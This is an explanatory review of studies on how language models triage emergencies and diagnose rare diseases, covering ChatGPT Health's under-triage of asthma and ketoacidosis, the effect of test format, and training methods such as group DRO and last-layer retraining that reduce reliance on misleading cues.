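Summaries of the study disagree about the error rate for non-urgent cases (the first row). The correct figure is roughly 65 per cent, which is the share of these cases that the system sent to a doctor, according to DHInsights (2026). epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) gives the error rate as 35 per cent, which is the share of correct answers.

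The system over-triaged 95.3 per cent of the non-urgent cases when it had only symptoms and history, and 34.4 per cent when it also had measurements. It did worst on a young adult with rectal bleeding, whom it sent to a doctor in 31 of 32 responses. It over-triaged blood in the urine after exercise in 19 of 32 responses. Both symptoms can be signs of cancer, so some of this caution is understandable.

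The 51.6 per cent result for emergencies drew the most attention. It comes from only two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). After a reviewer questioned the small number of scenarios, Ramaswamy and colleagues added four textbook emergencies.

| Emergency | Responses | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack, with measurements | 16 | 13 |
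| Asthma attack, symptoms only | 16 | 15 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, with measurements | 16 | 5 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16 | 0 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and torn aorta | 128 | 0 |

Across all six scenarios, the system under-triaged in 33 of 192 responses, or 17 per cent. Without the asthma attack scenario, it did so in 5 of 160, or 3 per cent. The reviewer also pointed out that the 16 conditions hardly changed the system's answers, so the study's 960 tests were not independent. The 28 misses on asthma are therefore closer to two observations than to 28. The textbook cases are also weaker evidence because the researchers ran them more than two weeks after the others, and OpenAI may have updated the system in between.

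### Naming the danger and advising a wait

The asthma patient had been wheezing for 12 hours and had used an inhaler four times with only partial relief. In the version with measurements, blood carbon dioxide was slightly raised, which in an asthma attack can mean that breathing will soon fail. In one explanation, ChatGPT Health described the result as "an early sign you're not ventilating as well", but it still advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In the diabetic case, several explanations named ketoacidosis and gave the same advice, although guidelines treat even a mild case as an emergency.

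Ignorance of the danger did not cause these misses. The explanations repeatedly cited the absence of warning signs. The asthma patient could still speak in full sentences and was not using the neck muscles to breathe, and the diabetic patient was alert and could keep fluids down. The X-ray program that overlooked collapsed lungs when there was no chest drain may have failed in a similar way. However, the explanations are only suggestive, because a model's stated reasons may not match what determined its choice.

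Another reviewer suggested that the system does badly on very mild and very severe cases because both are rare in training text. Ramaswamy and colleagues adopted this as a possible explanation, but it fits their results poorly. A torn aorta is much rarer than an asthma attack, yet the system never missed it. A sore throat with a mild fever is among the most common medical complaints, yet the system over-triaged it in 13 of 32 responses. The system may instead respond mainly to familiar warning signs, which would lead to both kinds of error. It would over-triage cases where blood meant little and under-triage an asthma attack when the patient could still talk. Nobody has tested this second explanation, and a few scenarios cannot confirm it.

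Checking the system's stated confidence would not have caught the errors. Confidence averaged 79.3 per cent for right answers and 76.1 per cent for wrong ones, and it was not significantly related to accuracy among responses to the same case.

Remarks from friends or family who played down the symptoms had no significant effect in cases with a single right answer. In borderline cases, they raised the share of responses that differed from the system's usual advice from 3.3 to 13.3 per cent. epocrates describes this as a marked shift towards less urgent care, but only 21 of the 40 responses that differed, counting those with and without such remarks, moved towards less urgent care.

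Ramaswamy and colleagues also checked when ChatGPT Health displayed a banner with a crisis line number. In one scenario about suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the patient described only symptoms, and in none when the message also contained normal laboratory results, which have no bearing on the risk. The researchers then added five more scenarios. Across all seven, the banner appeared in 41 of 224 responses, and in one of the new scenarios laboratory results made it more likely to appear. Because the irrelevant material changed the system's behaviour in no consistent direction, the pattern looks more like sensitivity to wording than a shortcut. The banner may also come from a separate program instead of the language model.

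### Does the test format explain the misses?

The prompt required a single-letter answer, limited the system to the information in the message, and ruled out clarifying questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) asked how much of the 51.6 per cent was due to these instructions. ChatGPT Health was not available in their region, so they tested other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

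Their first experiment used 17 scenarios of their own. On an asthma case, three of the five models recommended the emergency department in 0 to 24 per cent of runs when they had to answer with a letter, and in every run when they could answer in their own words. The two Claude models were right every time in both formats. Across all scenarios, models scored 70.1 per cent with messages written as a patient might write them and 63.6 per cent with the exam-style prompt. But the researchers changed the general instructions to the model as well as the answer format, and their ketoacidosis patient was much more obviously ill than the one in the original study.

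In the second experiment, six models received the original 60 cases in four formats with the same medical facts. A doctor checked the versions rewritten in a patient's words. When a model answered freely, two other language models assigned its answer to one of the four levels. Where these two disagreed, the last two rows of the table give both counts.

| | Original prompt | Original wording, free answer | Patient's wording, free answer | Patient's wording, one letter |
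|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all 60 cases | 81.8% | 80.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% |
| Under-triaged, the four asthma and ketoacidosis cases | 16.7% | 35.4% | 50.0% | 20.8% |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only: sent to the emergency department | 12 of 12 | 1 or 5 of 6 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only: sent to the emergency department | 4 of 12 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |

This time, free-text answers did slightly worse than letter answers, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues withdrew their earlier claim that natural conversation fixes the triage failures. In the four emergency cases, measured under-triage still ranged from 17 to 50 per cent depending on the format.

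Much of that range comes from converting free answers into letters on a four-level scale. The judges assigned every missed emergency in the free answers to "within 24 to 48 hours", although the advice was usually more urgent. For ketoacidosis with symptoms only, the models' advice was to check glucose and ketones at once, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not take them. A patient without a meter who followed this advice would go to hospital, but the plan counted as a miss because the scale has nothing between "now" and "within 24 to 48 hours". About 60 per cent of all the free answers made more urgent care conditional on information the model did not have, and 37 per cent asked the patient a question, which could not be answered in a single-message test.

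Because the models wrote a new answer in each format, the experiment cannot separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also compare their models' 16.7 per cent with ChatGPT Health's one miss in four on the basic version of each emergency case. This comparison understates how often ChatGPT Health missed emergencies, because it got the basic version of the symptoms-only asthma case right but missed the other 15 versions.

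In a follow-up, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) tested the same 60 cases on three small open models and found that the effect of multiple choice depended on the model. When messages were in a patient's words, the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 scored 55.0 per cent with letters and 71.7 per cent with free answers, while the 12-billion-parameter version scored 81.7 per cent with letters and 71.7 per cent with free answers. The third model also did better with letters, but the difference could be due to chance. The smaller Gemma often chose "in the next few weeks" when the right answer was "within 24 to 48 hours". Shuffling which letter stood for which option raised its score to 69.8 per cent, so the layout of the options had caused most of its problem with multiple choice.

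They also trained simple classifiers to detect emergencies from the models' internal activity. The classifiers reached an AUC of at least 0.95 while the models were processing the case. When the models chose an answer letter, the AUC was 0.87 and 0.84 for the two Gemma models and 0.53, about chance, for the third model. The information was therefore present while the models processed the case but harder to recover when they chose an answer. This resembles a system that identifies a danger and then advises waiting, but the classifiers do not show that the models used the information. When the researchers altered the internal features most closely tied to the answer format in the smaller Gemma model, at most two of its 60 answers changed.

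### What remains of the original finding

The study's firmest result is that ChatGPT Health repeatedly gave advice that was not urgent enough in one asthma scenario. The study does not establish that the system misses half of all emergencies. The six models in the reply recommended the emergency department for the version with measurements in all 12 runs of the original prompt, so that part of the failure is not common to all language models. ChatGPT Health apparently ran on GPT-5 mini, a smaller model, which may partly explain the difference.

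Nearly every model struggled with the symptoms-only version, but its right answer is disputed. The three doctors in the original study decided that a patient who can speak in full sentences after four inhaler doses must go to the emergency department immediately. The doctor who reviewed the reply's results did not accept this.

Neither study deliberately varied rarity. The most useful comparison is between the asthma attack and the textbook emergencies, which are all dangerous but differ in how obvious the danger is from the patient's condition. This comparison suggests that a missing warning sign matters more than rarity, but the evidence is weak because the diseases also differ in other ways.

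### Pooled results for rare diseases

A disease counts as rare if it affects fewer than one person in 2,000. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combined 19 results from 15 studies, covering 39,529 cases. On average, the systems put the right diagnosis first in 43.3 per cent of cases (95 per cent confidence interval 35.1 to 51.6). Individual results ranged from 19.3 to 82.0 per cent, and almost none of this variation was due to chance, so any one system's accuracy may be far from the average.

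The results varied partly because some models had help. Systems with a search function, extra training or a procedure for reasoning in several steps averaged 52.5 per cent, compared with 35.4 per cent for models working alone.

The choice of test cases mattered more. The average was 52.0 per cent on the RareBench collection and 21.7 per cent on the Phenopacket Store. Ultra-rare diseases, which affect fewer than one person in a million, make up 29.3 per cent of the diseases in RareBench and 52.8 per cent in the Phenopacket Store. The 30-point gap between the averages exaggerates the effect of rarity, because only the RareBench average includes systems with extra help. Among models without such help, the best in each study scored 32.3 to 46.0 per cent on RareBench and 19.9 to 23.6 per cent on the Phenopacket Store.

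Results from a third collection suggest that rarity is only part of the explanation. MAC Medline has almost the same share of ultra-rare diseases as RareBench, but models working alone scored only 16 to 20 per cent on it. Nearly every case is a different disease, and all the case reports date from after 2022. The training text of earlier models could not have included these reports, but it probably included some of the older cases in other collections. Nguyen and colleagues considered such leakage a risk for 18 of the 19 results and rated all 19 at high risk of bias. Eleven of the 19 results come from GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which are now old models.

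These comparisons are based on how rare a disease is among people, which is an imperfect guide to how often it appears in text. Results for MINT, a small model with extra training on rare diseases, give more direct evidence on the effect of training data. MINT ranked the right diagnosis first for 47.6 per cent of patients whose disease was in that extra training, and for 7.0 per cent of patients whose disease was not. The diseases missing from the extra training may have been harder to diagnose for other reasons, but the gap is large.

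*Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* (Reese, Chimirri and colleagues, 2026) found that language models still did worse than traditional programs at diagnosing rare diseases. The model o1-preview ranked the right diagnosis first in 23.6 per cent of the 5,213 cases. The traditional programs match a patient's findings against a curated database, which can have an entry for a disease even if people seldom write about it.

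### One common disease and one rare one

*Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models* (Wang, Yang and Guo, 2026) compared how well four Chinese models from early 2025 diagnosed a common disease and a rare one. It used 28 published cases of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease that affects about 380 million people, and 28 of relapsing polychondritis, a rare disease in which the immune system attacks cartilage. The models first read the patient's history and ranked three possible diagnoses. They then received the examination and test results and gave a final diagnosis.

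The models diagnosed COPD correctly in 82 to 93 per cent of cases at every stage. For polychondritis, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 32 to 71 per cent once it had the results, and Doubao 1.5's rose from 36 to 79 per cent. These two models had evidently learned enough about the disease to recognise it in most cases, but they often did not rank it first from the history alone.

Ranking a more common disease first at that stage is often reasonable, because polychondritis is so rare that a doctor may never see a case in practice. Doing so becomes harmful if nobody orders the tests that would reveal polychondritis.

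The two diseases also differ in more than rarity. Wang and colleagues chose polychondritis partly because it affects several organs, so recognising it means combining scattered signs, while COPD follows a consistent pattern. One of their error categories was for answers that favoured a common disease even though the model had identified clues to the rare one. But they describe the errors on polychondritis as mainly failures to recognise specific features and to take account of negative findings, such as a normal test result that rules something out. Because the study compares only one rare disease with one common one, it cannot show how much of the difference in results is due to rarity.

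### Real hospital notes

Published cases are tidier than most patients' records. For *MIMIC-RD* (2026), Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues sampled 1,000 patients from a large collection of American hospital records and used a program to find mentions of rare diseases. After four medical students checked the mentions, 145 patients remained. A second search extracted an average of about 128 symptoms and other findings per patient, far more than in the usual test collections. The researchers gave these lists to five open models and asked them to rank the ten most likely rare diseases.

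The best model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, put the right disease first in 20.3 per cent of cases and included it among its ten answers in 40.1 per cent. For a version of Llama 3 with extra biomedical training, the figures were 9.5 and 26.3 per cent. The models had to name only rare diseases, so a preference for frequent diseases cannot explain these misses unless the models also favour the more frequent of the rare ones.

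How typically a patient presented seems to have affected whether a model named the disease. Patients whose disease a model named had more of the findings that reference works list for that disease, and those it missed tended to have vaguer profiles. Of these rare-disease studies, only this one measured how typical each patient was, and it found a difference even though all the diseases were rare. However, the researchers did not vary typicality themselves, and some patients may have been in hospital for something unrelated to their rare disease, which would add many unrelated findings to their profiles.

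### How doctors compare

Doctors also miss rare diseases. Nguyen and colleagues cite an average delay of four to eight years before patients get the right diagnosis. A model that names the disease first in 43 per cent of written cases might be useful, but this figure can't be compared with the delay, which covers the whole search for a diagnosis, including the time before anyone recorded the decisive findings. A model in a test may receive those findings at the start.

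Few of these experiments gave doctors the same task as the model. The doctors in the ChatGPT Health study set the correct answers but did not take the test themselves. Doctors can also disagree about those answers. The doctor in the reply re-examined 15 contested responses and chose a level of care within the original study's accepted range for only six. Ranji writes in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that human clinicians currently have the advantage in real-world triage, but this is an experienced physician's judgement, not a result of the ChatGPT Health study.

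*MIMIC-RD* did not set out to compare models with hospital staff, and its data could not support a fair comparison because they include only diseases the staff had recorded and omit any they missed. Of the 15 studies that Nguyen and colleagues reviewed, one reported that physicians diagnosed more accurately with help from a system built on a language model. None followed new patients to see whether they got a diagnosis sooner.

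The rare-disease scores also leave out danger, because they count every missed diagnosis equally, however urgently the patient needs treatment.

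## What reduces errors on rare cases

ChatGPT Health named ketoacidosis and still advised the patient to wait, so more medical text in its training would probably not have changed that advice. Adding text works better for diseases that the training text hardly mentions. When a model instead follows a misleading cue, most research tries to correct it by changing how much weight training gives to each group of examples.

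### Training for the worst group

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made a test called Waterbirds by putting photographed birds on new backgrounds. Of the 4,795 training images, 3,498 show landbirds on land, 1,057 show waterbirds on water, 184 show landbirds on water and 56 show waterbirds on land. The background matches the label in 95 per cent of them.

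Let n be the number of training examples, n<sub>g</sub> the number in group g, and L<sub>g</sub> the mean loss on that group. Ordinary training minimises the average loss:

Σ<sub>g</sub> (n<sub>g</sub>/n) × L<sub>g</sub>.

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the highest group loss instead:

max<sub>g</sub> L<sub>g</sub>.

Waterbirds on land have a weight of 56/4,795, or 1.2 per cent, in the first formula. In the second, they alone determine the result whenever their loss is the highest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule based on the background has a loss of 0.05 on a majority group with 95 per cent of the examples and 3.0 on the minority group, while a rule based on the bird has a loss of 0.25 on both. Ordinary training selects the background rule because its average loss is 0.20, compared with 0.25 for the bird rule. Group DRO selects the bird rule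 because its highest group loss is 0.25, compared with 3.0 for the background rule.

The training program keeps a weight for each group, raises it while that group's loss is high, and uses it to scale the adjustments from the group's examples. This adds less than 5 per cent to training time. On Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7 to 91.4 per cent but lowered average accuracy from 97.0 to 93.5 per cent.

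Group DRO does little for a network that can memorise its whole training set, because the loss on every group is then close to zero and there is nothing more to correct. With the usual settings, group DRO and ordinary training both scored 41.1 per cent on the worst group in CelebA. Sagawa and colleagues had to combine group DRO with early stopping or a strong penalty on large weights. Adding the penalty to ordinary training instead lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0 to 21.3 per cent, because the network could no longer fit every example and fit the smallest groups worst.

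Labelling usually takes the most work, since someone has to record the background of every training image. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) notes that group DRO can also overfit small groups.

### Methods that need fewer labels

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, used a network's mistakes to find the minority groups:

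1. Train a network in the ordinary way, but stop early.
2. List the training examples it gets wrong.
3. Train a new network that sees each listed example many times for every time it sees the others.

A network trained only briefly relies heavily on the background, so its mistakes on Waterbirds included 87.5 per cent of the waterbirds on land. But more than half of its mistakes were waterbirds on water, where the background suggests the right label. Giving those images no extra weight lowered the second network's worst-group accuracy from 86.7 to 80.7 per cent. Part of the benefit therefore came from giving more weight to waterbirds in general, which make up only 23 per cent of the training set.

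Neither network uses group labels in training, but Liu and colleagues used a separate set with group labels to decide how long to train the first network and how often to repeat its mistakes. When they chose these settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5 per cent. A labelled set of 119 images was enough to avoid this drop, but with half as many images, worst-group accuracy was only 76.0 per cent.

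In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found that a network may already have learned the right features but give them too little weight. Their ordinary Waterbirds network scored 73.8 per cent on its worst group, but 93.7 per cent when the same birds appeared on a plain grey background. They therefore replaced only the network's last layer, which turns features into an answer, and fitted the new layer to a small dataset in which every group was equally common. This takes minutes on a single graphics processor, even with more than a million images.

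| Method | Where it needs group labels | Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Every training example | 63.7% → 91.4% | 97.0% → 93.5% |
| Just Train Twice | A smaller set for choosing settings | 72.6% → 86.7% | 97.3% → 93.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | A small set with balanced groups | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |

The starting points differ because each study tuned ordinary training differently. Gains were smaller on MultiNLI, the collection of sentence pairs in which negation is the cue. Worst-group accuracy there rose by 11.3 points with group DRO, 4.7 with Just Train Twice and 8.8 with last-layer retraining.

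Last-layer retraining works only if the network has kept the right feature. Shah and colleagues showed that networks ignored a photograph of a car or truck when the digit above it perfectly predicted the label. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the experiment with several kinds of picture and could usually recover the ignored feature from the network. Recovery was poorest for the cars and trucks when the digit always predicted the label. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that networks sometimes discard key attributes before the last layer. They improved worst-group accuracy on several standard tests by using features from all layers.

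All three methods need information about where the cue fails. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) describes the balanced set as data unaffected by the cue, and nobody can assemble such a set without knowing the cue. Reweighting could not have corrected the network that sorted stars and moons by location, because location gave the right answer for every training example.

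### Corrections for language models

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (Gui and Ji, 2025) cites a proof that models cannot generalise to shifted data without extra information of this kind. In Gui and Ji's own method, that information is the assumption that the names of things in a logic problem should not affect the answer. A language model replaces every event with a placeholder, and a program turns the placeholders into random letters, so "husbands set the alarm" might become "K = 1". A second model trains on the altered problems, and new problems go through the same replacement before this model answers them.

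They tried this on a 3-billion-parameter model with PrOntoQA, a set of yes-or-no logic problems. The shifted test swaps events so that the statements contradict common sense. In the runs below, the model gave only an answer, without writing out any reasoning.

| Training data | Same-distribution test | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ordinary problems | 99.75% | 61.5% |
| 100 problems with letters | 89.0% | 83.75% |
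| 90% of the collection, ordinary | 100.0% | 58.0% |
| 90% of the collection, with letters | 99.25% | 91.5% |

More ordinary training data did not improve the score on the shifted test. Gui and Ji describe the loss on the same-distribution test as within 3 per cent. This is true for the large training set, but with 100 training problems the loss was nearly 11 points.

Replacing names with letters removes only the cues contained in the names. On CLadder, the set of causal questions that Clarke and colleagues found to be full of shortcuts, training on 100 problems with letters raised the shifted score from 60.1 to 64.4 per cent. But the probabilities in each question stay in the same order, so a model can still use the shortcut of comparing the first two. The method also suits only tasks in which names are irrelevant. If a patient's "chest pain" became "K", a triage system would lose the information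 it needs.

Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, come closest to a correction that needs no sign of the cue. Their method handles questions with fixed answers, such as whether a hospital note shows that the patient has diabetes. A language model processes text in successive layers, and researchers can calculate after each layer how far the model favours "yes" over "no". The method compares this margin at an early layer and at the last one:

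- If both favour the same answer and the margin has grown by more than a set amount, it pushes the model further towards that answer.
- If both favour "yes" but the margin has not grown enough, it pushes towards "no".
- Otherwise, it leaves the answer alone.

The method subtracts 2α times the early margin from the later one, where α sets the strength of the correction. With α = 0.5, an early margin of 1.2 and a later margin of 0.9 give 0.9 − 1.2 = −0.3, so the answer changes from "yes" to "no".

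On notes covering 16 diseases, this method corrected 17.7 per cent of a Llama model's errors and made 1.3 per cent of its correct answers wrong. Because the model had many more correct answers than errors, the method corrected only about two errors for each correct answer it turned wrong. Asking the model to reason step by step was far worse, because it corrected 35.7 per cent of errors but made 47.5 per cent of correct answers wrong.

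Sakib and colleagues also changed the patient's stated gender in cases where it was irrelevant to the diagnosis. With their method, the share of answers that changed as a result fell from 25.1 to 21.5 per cent overall, and from 53.5 to 38.0 per cent for high blood pressure, but rose for two diseases. Nobody had to specify gender as the cue, but the method still needed labelled examples to set its strength and the growth threshold. Most of the model's reliance on gender remained. All the models they tested had 7 or 8 billion parameters.

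### Adding rare facts to training

When only one or two documents describe a subject, developers can have a language model rewrite them many times, as summaries, dialogues or questions and answers, and continue pretraining on the results. This should help because models recall facts better when the training data repeats them in varied wording and at short intervals. If a document names a band and then its bassist, a rewrite that names the bassist first would also train the model to recall the band from the bassist.

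Rewriting adds no new facts, and it can spread mistakes. If the rewriting model gets a dose wrong in one version out of 50, the other 49 outweigh it. But a model that tends to replace an unfamiliar drug name with a familiar one may make that mistake in most versions.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis*, used a related approach for rare diseases. They trained models on 149,341 texts: 48,852 patient records, 35,722 medical texts and guidelines, 30,101 case reports and 34,666 synthetic cases. On average, this improved accuracy by 11.8 per cent on records from the hospitals that had supplied training data, 9.6 per cent on records from other hospitals and 4.4 per cent on RareBench. These figures reflect training on all four kinds of text, so they do not show how much the synthetic cases contributed.

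The finished model, RareSeek-R1, was also trained on worked diagnoses. It put the right disease first in 71.9 per cent of 283 cases from other hospitals, compared with 57.8 per cent for GPT-5. On RareBench, which mostly lists findings without the full notes, RareSeek-R1 scored 39.2 per cent and GPT-5 scored 35.3 per cent. RareSeek-R1 was still weak on some groups of diseases, scoring 28.6 per cent on rare immune disorders.

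The information the model received about each patient affected its accuracy more than the extra training did. On records from the original hospitals, it scored 68.4 per cent with the full notes and 19.2 per cent with only a list of findings extracted from them. However, these patients already had a diagnosis, and Yang and colleagues list genetic results and responses to treatment among the useful details in the notes. A drug that doctors prescribe for only one disease reveals their diagnosis, much as a chest drain reveals a collapsed lung. Accuracy may therefore be lower for patients without a diagnosis.

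### When searching fails

A model that can look up a fact doesn't need to have memorised it, and in Kandpal and colleagues' experiments, looking facts up helped most with rare ones. RareSeek-R1 can search a database that links gene variants, symptoms and diseases. The search helped most when a patient's record came with a list of suspect variants, which are much more specific search terms than a fever or a rash.

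A search can't find knowledge that nobody has written down. Badhe and colleagues count practical knowledge that people seldom record, such as how specialists work towards a diagnosis, as part of the long tail. A search on such a subject may still return a page about something similar and more common, which gives the model a source for the wrong answer.

In other cases the database contains the right disease, but the search misses it. Exomiser, a traditional program that matches patients' findings against a database, was tested on 263 patients whose notes contained more than four findings typical of their disease. When it received every extracted finding, it included the right disease in its top five for 13.4 per cent of them. With only the typical findings, it did so for 42.7 per cent. The database was the same both times, so the additional findings had made the search less accurate. Doctors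 cannot filter the findings this way, because they would need to know the diagnosis first.

A model may also fail to search at all. Badhe and colleagues report that models often give outdated information about events after their training data ends. When a model gives an outdated answer with high confidence, nothing obvious would prompt it to check.

Training against needless searches could make this worse. Yang and colleagues deducted half a point for needless tool calls but nothing for missing ones. Suppose the judging model wrongly labels one in five useful searches on obscure subjects as needless. The average penalty for a useful search is then 0.1 points, so searching increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than ten percentage points.

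### Thresholds, tests and referral

Cost-based thresholds address errors that remain even when a model knows the danger. If a miss is C times as bad as a false alarm, the rule from the section on dangerous cases, to escalate when P > 1/(1 + C), is the same as

ln(P/(1 − P)) + ln C > 0.

A developer can therefore apply it without retraining, by adding a constant to the model's score for "dangerous". For C = 1,000 the constant is 6.9, which raises the score of the earlier case, with its 1.6 per cent chance of danger, from −4.1 to 2.8.

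Sakib and colleagues found that adding a constant to every answer made more right answers wrong than wrong answers right, at every size they tried, whether the constant was positive or negative. But they counted all errors equally, while a cost-based threshold weights errors by their severity.

The rule depends on accurate probabilities, and balanced training data distort them. If half of a model's training cases were dangerous but only 1 in 1,000 real cases is, an output of 90 per cent means real odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9 per cent. The uncorrected score is already too high by about ln 1,000, so adding another ln 1,000 would treat a miss as about a million times as bad as a false alarm.

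Tests that include extra dangerous cases need the same correction. Suppose a system catches 450 of 500 dangerous cases and raises 25 false alarms on 500 harmless ones. In the test, 95 per cent of its alarms are correct. In 100,000 real cases with the base rate above, it would catch 90 dangerous cases and raise 4,995 false alarms, so fewer than 2 per cent of its alarms would be correct. The test is still the best way to measure misses, provided that developers report the two error rates separately and recalculate the number of alarms expected in real use.

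Sending doubtful cases to a person helps only if they include the ones the model gets wrong, and ChatGPT Health's stated confidence would not have identified those. Referring every case of a kind known to cause errors, such as asthma attacks, would be safer but would take up far more of doctors' time.

Human review helps less when the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the model. Suppose the model and the reviewer would each miss 20 of 100 dangerous cases on their own, and the reviewer checks all 100. If their misses are unrelated, about four cases get past both. If both overlook the same patients because the usual sign is absent, all 20 get past both.

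The RareSeek-R1 paper reports that the model performed as well as experienced physicians and that doctors consistently improved when they used it. This is encouraging, but doctors can improve simply by adopting a model's correct answers. To find out how often people catch a model's errors, researchers would need to take the cases the model got wrong and compare doctors who saw its answer with doctors who did not.

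### What the corrections cost

On 10,000 images in the proportions of the Waterbirds training set, group DRO would make 650 errors and ordinary training 300. About 117 of those images would show waterbirds on land. If these were the worst group under ordinary training, group DRO would get at least 32 more of them right, but for each one it would make up to 12 additional errors on other images. Group DRO is therefore the better choice if errors on the small group are much more harmful than other errors, but not if all errors matter equally. Sagawa and colleagues also found that a setting that favoured small groups too strongly improved performance on them but worsened it on large ones.

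A correction can also introduce a new cue. When Gui and Ji added worked examples to GPT-4o's prompt, its accuracy fell from 80.25 to 73.5 per cent on the logic problems that contradict common sense but stayed at 86.5 per cent on the ordinary ones. They suspect that the examples introduced misleading associations. Replacing events with letters could also have introduced one if the first event had always become A, so the program assigns letters at random.

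Synthetic cases carry a similar risk. A model that writes thousands of cases of a rare disease will tend to give most of them the textbook symptoms. Cases without those symptoms would then make up an even smaller share of the training data.
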